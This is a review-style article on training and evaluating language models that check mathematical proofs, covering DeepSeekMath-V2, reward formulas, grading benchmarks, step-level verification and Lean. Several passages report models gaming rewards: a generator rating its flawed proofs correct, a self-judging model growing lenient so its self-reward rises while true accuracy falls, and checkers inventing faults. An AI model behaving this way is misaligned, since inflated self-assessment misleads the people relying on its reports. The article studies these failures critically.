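| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
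| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to judge solutions and made the 3B model worse at it. The same pattern appeared when the 1.5B model judged its own solutions during training. But the 7B model gained 4.4 points at judging from training to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to check. The paper's claim that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to check solutions therefore holds better for the smaller models, and the researchers didn't test any models larger than 7B.

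More surprisingly, training a model to check answers improved its solving to about the level reached by training it to solve. The 7B model trained to check wrote only about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the one trained to solve, though it did worse on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%). The researchers think it had learned to recheck only when something was wrong. Training to check may have improved solving because a model often judges an answer by working out its own, which gives it practice at solving.

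Training to check also made the model's verdicts more useful for choosing among attempts. Adding the 1.5B model's own verdicts to a majority vote on MATH-500 raised its score from 55.2% to 56.4% when it had been trained to check, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% when it had been trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best average solving scores, 22.7% and 40.3%.

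Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, had already trained models to solve and check in a single process. They found that as a model improves, right solutions come to dominate the ones it has to judge, so they made the reward for a correct verdict depend on how hard the problem was. If a share *c* of the model's attempts at a problem are right, then

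- passing a right solution earns 2(1 − c)
- failing a wrong solution earns 2c

Suppose six of eight attempts are right, and a checker earns 0.5 points for passing a right attempt and 1.5 for failing a wrong one. A checker that passes all eight earns 3 points, as does one that fails all eight, while a perfect checker earns 6. With a flat reward of 1 point per correct verdict, passing all eight would earn 6 of a possible 8 points.

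On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 83.6% of the problems after this training, compared with 81.4% after training to solve alone. Its verdicts on its own solutions were 87.2% accurate, up from 73.2% before training, but accepting every solution would have been about 84% accurate. The trained model rejected only 22 of its 80 or so wrong solutions, as calculated from the published scores. Adding the verdicts to a majority vote of 16 attempts raised the score from 86.0% to 87.2%.

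### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

Both of these methods need an answer key, which proofs don't have. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in prose, and then to check its own proofs.

DeepSeek's researchers began with 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0.

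The checker had to write an analysis of each proof and end with a score. If the mathematicians' score was *s* and the checker's was *s′*, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

as long as it used the required format. This reward has a loophole. A checker that gives a flawed proof the right score for the wrong reason still gets the full reward, so it can do well while inventing faults.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the checker's analyses, and the researchers trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier tests whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the first checker's score. The researchers multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the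 accuracy of the first checker's scores stayed the same.

The second checker awarded those quality ratings, and its instructions cover only the faults that an analysis reports. If an analysis finds no faults, the second checker must treat that part as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The rise to 0.96 therefore shows that the first checker invented fewer faults, but not that it missed fewer. The first checker is penalized for missing a fault only if it also gets the score wrong.

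Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AdvancedMathBench* that rewarding the reasons helps. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs that experts had labelled. They rewarded one version only for its verdict, and the other also for giving reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

| Checker | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
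| Before this training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Before training, the model's approval of a proof multiplied the odds that the proof was valid by about 1.6. That factor rose to about 2.0 after the first kind of training and 2.4 after the second. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two kinds of training reflects only a few proofs. Both kinds also made the model reject more valid proofs, which Kong and colleagues largely reversed by adding valid proofs to the training data.

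### Paying the generator to admit its mistakes

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs, using the checker's score as the reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. It could repair a proof once the checker had pointed out the problem, but it didn't assess its own work as strictly as the checker did.

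They therefore made the generator follow each proof with an assessment in the checker's format, and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the assessment)

Here *s* is the checker's score for the proof and *s′* is the generator's own score. The second checker rates the quality. A response in the wrong format receives no reward.

For the earlier equation |x − 2| + |x| = 4, suppose the generator "proves" that 3 is the only root without considering negative numbers. The missing case invalidates the proof, so the checker scores it 0. If the generator rates its proof complete, with a score of 1, it is off by a full point and its reward is 0. If it scores the proof 0 and explains that the proof omits negative x, its reward is 0.24. If it adds the missing case, finds the root −1 and correctly rates the new proof complete, its reward is 1.

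| Checker's score for the proof | Generator claims success | Generator admits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor gap) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 (checker overlooks a fatal flaw) | 1.00 | 0.76 |

In the first two rows, the generator gets a higher reward for assessing its proof honestly, and a still higher one for repairing it. In the last row, the checker also misses the negative numbers. The generator then loses 0.24 by giving itself 0 for a real flaw, because the formula compares its self-assessment with the checker's score, not with whether the proof is correct. The reward therefore trains the generator to agree with the checker, and this rewards honesty only when the checker is right.

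A generator may also suspect a flaw without being able to find it. Under the second checker's published rules, if the generator scores its proof 0 without identifying a fault, that assessment gets a quality rating of 0.5, which is worth 0.12 if the proof does deserve 0. Claiming success is worth 0.24 if the proof is right. If the proof must either be right or deserve 0, the generator does better to claim success whenever it thinks its chance of being right is above one in three.

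### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the checker needed new examples to learn from. Mathematicians labelled these at first, with the checker's analyses to help them. Later, the researchers automated the job:

1. The checker analyses each new proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the second checker gives several opinions on whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
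3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to a mathematician.

This procedure relies on the observations that more analyses give more chances to catch a flaw and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

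The fourth rule is the risky one. If every analysis misses a flaw in a proof, that proof enters the training data labeled as perfect, and the next checker learns to pass proofs with similar flaws.

### Searching until a proof passes 64 checks

The final model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, writing an analysis each time. It then selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that found faults. The model writes a revised proof for every pair, so each round produces 512 new proofs and requires nearly 33,000 checks. The search stops when one proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

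With 64 checks, even a low rate of invented faults would cause many sound proofs to be rejected. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time. A flaw that each check had an independent 5% chance of catching would get past all 64 less than 4% of the time. These odds don't apply to a flaw that every check is bound to miss.

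With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the top human.

### Who judged the gains

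Some of the paper's results come from mathematicians and others from the checkers that DeepSeek had trained.

| Result | Judge |
|---|---|
| Scores on the IMO, China and Putnam problems | Mathematicians |
| Scores on IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | DeepSeek's own experts |
| Quality of analyses rising from 0.85 to 0.96 | The second checker |
| Better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | The trained checker, by majority of 8 analyses |
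| Better proofs after up to seven rounds of self-revision | The trained checker, by majority of 32 analyses |
| The model's ability to pick its own best proofs | The trained checker, by majority of 32 analyses |

The last three results are weak evidence about self-verification because the generator was trained to write proofs that this kind of checker accepts. A proof with a flaw that the generator and the checker both miss would count as a success.

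A model's scores can be too high even when it is grading another model's work. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench. Its grades averaged 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from DeepSeek's experts. Combining the model's grades more strictly gave 57.7%.

The competition results are much stronger evidence, but they measure the whole system. On the problems that the model fully solved, its proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually pointed out the real flaws in its own proofs. This is encouraging, though the model failed to fully solve only four of the 24 problems. Shao and colleagues don't report how many flawed proofs passed all 64 checks, so we can't tell how strongly a pass indicates that a proof is correct.

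It's also unclear how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted DeepSeek's method for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but dropped that part of the reward. The system combined three versions of the model, two of which checked proofs during the search, and a proof had to pass 16 checks. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required. So a system can reach that level without rewarding the generator for assessing itself, at least if it is trained to check proofs in other ways.

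The system's own checks had put the score at about 32, roughly two points more than the graders gave. It got full marks on four problems, so the difference came from the other two. The overestimate was small, since the checks had given those two proofs only about 4 of the 14 points available, and the graders gave them one point each. A separate panel of models made the same error, which Moshkov and colleagues call a "shared blind spot".

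### The objection that the training is circular

A model that learns from its own judgments may become more confident in its mistakes. If it accepts a flawed argument, the reward makes that argument more likely next time, and nothing in the training loop corrects the error.

Training a model on its own judgements can make it worse at its task. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, such as a length limit or a banned word, and had the same model judge whether its responses complied. Such a model can increase its reward by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently, and the training doesn't favour the first. The model drifted towards judging every response compliant. The reward it gave itself rose while its true score, which a program measured, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

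When the researchers used a frozen copy of the model as the judge, so that training couldn't make the judge more lenient, the score ended at 73.8%. Freezing the judge prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing useful from the frozen judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 84.0% after the same 200 steps.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a system called SPELL in which a checker that trains on its own majority votes can end up labelling every response as correct.

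Training on self-made labels can still work for a while. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the model's most common answer was used as the answer key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because most wrong attempts don't match a wrong key, so they correctly receive no reward. The wrong attempts that do match are rewarded, and if they become more common, training increasingly reinforces the error.

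DeepSeek's method avoids the most serious form of this problem by training the checker first and then training the generator against it, so the generator can't raise its reward by making the checker more lenient during training. The generator can still learn to write proofs with flaws that the checker misses, and each new checker starts from a model that has learned both to write and to check proofs.

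### Replies to the objection

The first reply is that the training doesn't start from the model's own verdicts. DeepSeek's checkers learned from mathematicians' scores before they labelled anything. Dash and colleagues also used labelled examples to stabilise their model. They added some of its recent responses, which it had labelled itself, and penalised it for approving parts of responses that had failed overall. It then reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about three points.

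Labels from the start of training may not cover the mistakes a stronger model makes later, so it matters what experts label. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random.

Training a model to be less lenient can make it reject more true statements. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts so that it would agree less readily. After training, the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

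A second reply is to review the first checker's findings, as DeepSeek's second checker does. This helps much more when the first checker reports faults that don't exist than when it misses real ones.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* proposes a third approach, using reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in an attempt can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. The researchers therefore used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student. The teacher saw the reference solution and wrote a verdict with comments, and the student learned to produce what the teacher would have written from the attempt alone. Training also rewarded the student for correct verdicts. Once trained, the student could verify attempts without a reference.

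In tests, the trained checker commented on a solution and the generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, the final score was 27.4%, compared with 20.6% when the untrained model did the checking. On the hardest science questions, the trained checker raised the score from 1.5% to 21.0%, while an untrained one reached only 2.1%. Solutions were scored against known answers, so a lenient checker couldn't have inflated the results. The untrained checker's ratings rose from round to round, but accuracy did not improve.

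Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly in these experiments. Adding a second checker in DeepSeek's style had little effect, but the researchers used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have DeepSeek's own checker, so this isn't a fair test of the original.

The method needs problems that somebody has already solved, at least during training. The scores measure only whether the final answers are correct, so they don't show whether the revised reasoning was sound.

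Software can also supply the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to label the steps of proofs, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels to check steps written in ordinary prose. On Hard2Verify, which has expert labels, this checker scored 9.7 points higher than one trained the same way on human labels from PRM800K. When choosing among several proofs of olympiad problems, it picked a correct one more often than chance, while the checker trained on PRM800K did about as well as chance.

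## Checking long proofs, in prose and with a proof assistant

A problem that asks for a proof states the conclusion, so good and bad attempts all end with the same statement. A checker therefore can't solve the problem itself and compare answers, but has to judge the argument. The proof assistant Lean can do this for a formal proof, but a person or a language model has to do it for a proof in prose.

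A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at grading them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with Google's Gemini Deep Think, which had won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model graded olympiad proofs correctly only half the time.

### Grading olympiad proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad for school students. For each solution, they started with a correct proof, picked a target grade from 0 to 7, and added errors that should lower the proof to that grade under the marking scheme. Of the 71 errors they planted, 27 were logical gaps, 18 were misapplied theorems and only 8 were slips in calculation.

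They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − D / D_chance

Here D is the average squared difference between the two graders' grades for the same solution. D_chance is the same average taken over all possible pairings of one grader's grades with the other's. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one.

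Suppose one grader gives four solutions 0, 2, 5 and 7, and another gives them 1, 2, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 4, so their average, D, is 1.25. Pairing each of the first grader's marks with each of the second's gives 16 pairs, with an average squared difference of 10.5, so kappa is 1 − 1.25/10.5, or 0.88. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when one of them gives every solution the same mark.

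Two experts who graded the solutions agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues set the minimum for a model at 0.70, a guideline from automated scoring in education, and no model reached it. The best scored 0.69 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and 0.53 without them.

They tested 16 models, some of them with longer reasoning both on and off:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini
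- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview
- DeepSeek V3.2, V4 Flash and V4 Pro
- Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters
- two sizes of Prometheus 2, an open model for grading

GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 are not on the list, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 grade proofs.

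The table shows results for some of these models, using the average of 16 grades for each solution. The last two columns show how many points too high (+) or too low (−) the model's grades were on average.

| Grader | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Bias with reference | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
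| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

The best model's grades were further from the experts' than its kappa suggests. The experts' grades differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was off by 1.25 points with the reference and 2.04 without it.

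A reference solution usually helped, though GPT-5-mini graded better without one. The reference also made most of these graders more generous. Ospanov and colleagues think the marking scheme leads smaller models to award most of the points on each line. The test's design may also have contributed, because each flawed solution was an edited copy of the reference and so matched most of it.

The paper's own method, MABGrader, has the model write a justification for each of the eight possible grades. The same model then rates how fair each justification is, returning more often to the grades that look promising or uncertain. With a reference solution, kappa rose from 0.45 under a majority vote of 16 grades to 0.63 under MABGrader for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't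 grade a proof of something nobody has proved before.

Training on artificial examples had the same limitation. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors. The model's kappa on such solutions rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with a reference, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without one.

None of the graders was marking its own work, and a model that checks its own proof has no reference solution either.

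### Making the checker write out every step

A prose proof leaves out steps that its author considers routine, and a mistake can hide in the omission. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the checker fill in those steps instead of asking it whether it sees a flaw. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model splits the proof into single deductions and marks each one as open.
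2. It expands each open step into a more detailed derivation of the same conclusion by the same route. It lists what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside literature, and which routine facts it uses. An assumption made for one case expires when that case ends.
3. It marks the step as verified only if the derivation is complete and every outside theorem has either a proof or a precise source. It must also confirm that the theorem applies here.
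4. It marks the step as flawed only if it can name a specific false statement or invalid inference. It then investigates that objection again and reopens the step if the problem turns out to be a matter of wording or convention.
5. The proof passes if every step is verified. It fails if the model confirms a flaw, or if five further rounds bring no progress.

The second rule tracks branches the way Jaśkowski's boxes do. The last rule means the checker can reject a proof just because it couldn't complete a step, even if it found no error.

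Sun tested the procedure on 21 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. A checker got credit for catching an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Checking procedure | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
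|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, writing out every step | 8 | 10 |

Writing out every step was the only procedure that caught all ten invalid proofs. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking missed one of them but accepted one more valid proof, so both methods gave 18 correct verdicts. Catching ten out of ten is also compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 26%, so the result doesn't show that the method will catch every invalid proof.

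A much simpler prompt did better still. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, it classified all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included discussions of these problems, which were already public. The same worry applies to the other models. For the main experiments, Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the model had come across First Proof material, but logs can't show what a model remembers from training.

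### Rewriting a proof as small modules

Barkallah and colleagues also make the proof more explicit before checking it. Their method, Pseudo-Formalization, rewrites a proof as a set of modules in ordinary language. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof that leads from one to the other. The rewritten proof also records two kinds of link:

- Which modules use the conclusions of which others. These links must never form a loop, since a loop would make the argument circular.
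- Which modules inherit premises from a larger one. A lemma inside a section that begins "let S be a vector space" inherits that premise without repeating it.

A language model does the rewriting and can compare the new version with the original to correct discrepancies. The model then checks each module in a separate call. It sees the module's full premises, conclusion and proof, along with the premises and conclusions of any other modules the proof uses. It assumes those other modules are correct, but must confirm that their premises hold before the proof uses their conclusions. Finally, the model combines the objections into a verdict, and the user can choose whether typos count. The researchers run the procedure several times and reject a proof if any run rejects it, as in pessimistic verification.

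This format deals with both earlier example equations. For |x − 2| = 2x + 1, the module that derives x = −3 has x ≥ 2 among its premises. A later module that lists −3 as a root would have to show that −3 is at least 2, which it can't. For |x − 2| + |x| = 4, the modules for the cases x ≥ 2 and 0 ≤ x < 2 are both correct. The top module must then derive "3 is the only root" from them, and its checker is given two premises, neither of which covers negative numbers. The checker could still miss the gap, but the gap is now confined to a module of a few lines. If the rewriting model states the conclusion only as "3 is a root", the gap is hidden again.

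The researchers give a real example from a solution to an olympiad problem. The solution first showed that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma wrongly inferred from this that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition, but its members have different signs. The rewritten proof placed the earlier result beside the lemma that misused it, and the checker rejected the lemma.

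They tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini on the 200 expert-labelled solutions in Hard2Verify. With eight runs per proof, both the new method and direct checking found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the new method flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. Part of the improvement came from the rewriting alone, because a single check of the whole rewritten proof worked better than checking the original.

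Separate checks may help because each one involves less text. In the tests, longer proofs did not have longer modules, so the model never had to process a whole long proof at once.

### What checkers miss in research mathematics

Research papers are longer than olympiad solutions, and their steps rely on results the reader is supposed to know. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight runs, with or without the modules, although it did better with them. It also flagged several other places in each paper. Some of those objections may be right, because the authors may not have found or mentioned all their mistakes.

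A smaller test used 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, for which mathematicians had written referee reports explaining what was wrong as well as where. A checker therefore couldn't get credit for objecting to the right line for the wrong reason. One run with GPT-5.5 and modules found 66% of the 24 errors, compared with 54% for direct checking, a difference of about three errors. With both methods, about three-quarters of the objections were right. Running the check more often raised the share of errors found with modules to 71% but barely changed the share found by direct checking.

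The errors that get past checkers on these problems often involve outside knowledge. Sun's set included a flawed proof by Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, and all three simpler procedures accepted it in every run. Sun blames false claims written in a rigorous style, in an area the model didn't know well. Writing out every step exposed the problem, because the checker then had to find a source for each outside theorem and check whether the theorem's conditions held in the proof.

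The referees for First Proof raised similar objections. One proof gave an incorrect definition of a technical term and then reasoned from it. Another asserted that a certain duality reverses a relation between two objects, when it needed to prove this. Checking the algebra would not have helped in either case. Barkallah and colleagues therefore told their checker to look up cited definitions, confirm that each cited result applied, and try to find counterexamples. They also had it check first that the proof addressed the assigned problem.

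False rejections on research problems often come from conventions that experts don't state. Sun's procedure rejected three valid proofs for this reason. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that was "positive semi-definite". The checker rejected them because the general definition allows zeros on the diagonal, but the experts assumed that the entries were positive, as they are for the matrices normally used in that area. In the third case, experts took for granted that the groups were linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The checker accepted that proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

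These rejections aren't clearly wrong. An expert in the field would accept the proofs, but a reader from another field might want the assumption stated. Anyone who uses such a checker should decide beforehand which reader's standard it should apply.

### Checking prose and code together

AI systems often submit computer code with their proofs, and a checker can test each against the other. In the Ramanujan Challenge, a research group at the Technion in Israel posed ten problems about formulas for constants such as π. The group had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. It received 228 submissions, which together contained 4,802 pages of prose and more than a million lines of code.

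*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for grading prose proofs accompanied by code. A program first runs the code and reports whether it works. One model call then summarises the prose proof and lists its problems, and another does the same for the code. Neither call receives the other's material, so a claim in the prose can't influence the reading of the code. A third call compares the two summaries and lists conflicts. The grader receives all of this before deciding whether the proof and the code are correct, partial or seriously flawed.

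Three fairly small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, graded 137 submissions with and without this pipeline. The table compares their verdicts with those of human experts. The first and third rows are calculated from the published counts and percentages and treat partial work as incorrect.

| | Without pipeline | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect prose proofs passed | 12% | 8% |
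| Correct prose proofs rejected | 28% | 36% |
| Incorrect code passed | 30% | 15% |
| Agreement with experts on prose | 66% | 63% |
| Agreement with experts on code | 54% | 63% |

Sorani and colleagues report that false acceptances for prose were 7.1% and 4.9% of all verdicts. The total includes verdicts on correct proofs, so these figures understate the chance that an incorrect proof will pass.

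For prose proofs, the pipeline made the graders stricter but not more accurate overall. A pass did become stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that a proof was correct by about 8, up from 6. If one proof in ten is correct, a passed proof then has a 47% chance of being correct instead of 41%. However, the stricter graders reject more than a third of the correct proofs, which matters a lot if nobody looks at the rejected ones again.

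The pipeline's benefit is clearer for code, although without it the graders did no better than if they had called every piece of code "partial".

The expert verdicts weren't independent of AI either, because the reviewers read AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex as an assistant. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission. If the reviewers and the graders missed the same error, the graders' verdict counts as correct in the table. The study also didn't test the parts of the pipeline separately, so it can't show whether running the code, summarising it or comparing it with the prose contributed most to the results.

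### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules, regardless of who or what wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether the writer would have missed an error in it.

Lean's check covers the errors that make non-linear reasoning hard to verify in prose. Lean tracks which assumptions apply at each point, so a result proved in the case x ≥ 2 still depends on that assumption when it is used outside the case. It also rejects a proof by cases unless the cases cover every possibility. Lean would not accept a proof that 3 is the only real root of |x − 2| + |x| = 4, because −1 is also a root.

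A Lean file can still contain gaps, but the writer has to mark them with "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or "axiom", which introduces a statement without proving it. A program can easily find both. In submissions to the Ramanujan Challenge's eight main problems, Sorani and colleagues judged none of the Lean code with these placeholders to be correct, compared with 58% of the code without them.

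Proof assistants can themselves have faults. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, the kind that could let a false theorem through. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he rejects both the claim that Lean code guarantees a paper is right and the claim that bugs, together with AI systems' tendency to exploit loopholes, make Lean checks nearly worthless.

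Someone also has to run the check, which can take a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until it compiled, which it did after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

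### What the formal statement means

Lean verifies the theorem only as the file states it. A person who reads Lean usually has to check whether that statement means the same thing as the prose.

Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. An obvious way to state it in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, so in this case the mistake would be discovered.

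A formal statement that misstates the original claim is more dangerous when it happens to be true. Suppose someone formalises the claim that 3 is the only root of |x − 2| + |x| = 4, but declares x to be a natural number. Lean will accept a proof of this version because it is true, but the prose claim about all real numbers is still false, since −1 is also a root. The missing case is now an error in the statement rather than in the proof, so Lean can't detect it.

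For an ordinary theorem, an expert can often read the formal statement in a minute. For others it takes much longer, because the statement depends on definitions that Lean's carefully reviewed main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. Buzzard gives two examples:

- A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.
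- The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on a library that AI wrote. About 5,600 lines of it contain definitions that determine what the theorem says. In November 2026 Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

In the second case, Buzzard regards the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a classification, which lists every possible group of a certain kind. A wrong definition of one group would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would compile. The argument is weaker for a theorem that stays true when someone accidentally weakens it, as in the example with natural numbers.

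The Ramanujan Challenge shows that errors in formalising statements do occur in practice. Sorani and colleagues examined four Lean submissions for one of the open conjectures. One was a complete and correct proof, one proved only partial results, and two didn't formalise the conjecture's statement at all.

A language model could check whether the formal statement matches the prose one, though it would sometimes wrongly accept or reject a match, as with any other check. But it would have to compare only the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

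### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written. The company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

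The next day, the company withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

A prose checker can easily miss a sign error in a long calculation, but Lean can't accept a proof that contains one. Such an error can also spread between papers. A checker that took the first paper's construction as given could have found every later step in the other two correct.

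OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that the company was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them, but it describes no check for the other proofs. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the notes accompanying the papers warn that results without a formal version may contain errors and that the degree of verification varies.

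If the model attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI published results on 372, then some selection process separated the apparent successes from the failures. For the papers without Lean code, a reader's confidence depends on how often that process accepts a wrong proof, which the announcement doesn't report. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers is a low rate, but it counts only the errors that someone has found. Finding them takes specialists, and five weeks after the release Buzzard still counted only those three.

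### The dispute over what the Lean code shows

Some papers have Lean code that doesn't formally prove their main result. Of the 290 theorems that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the main theorem. (The 290 would be 40% of the papers, which doesn't quite match the 45%.) One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement.

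In OpenAI's defence, it never claimed that every Lean file proved its paper's main theorem. It published the code for anyone to inspect, warned about errors and withdrew the faulty papers within a day. Buzzard suspects that some formalisations were still unfinished when the company decided to publish. An incomplete formal proof is more useful than none, because it verifies the parts it covers.

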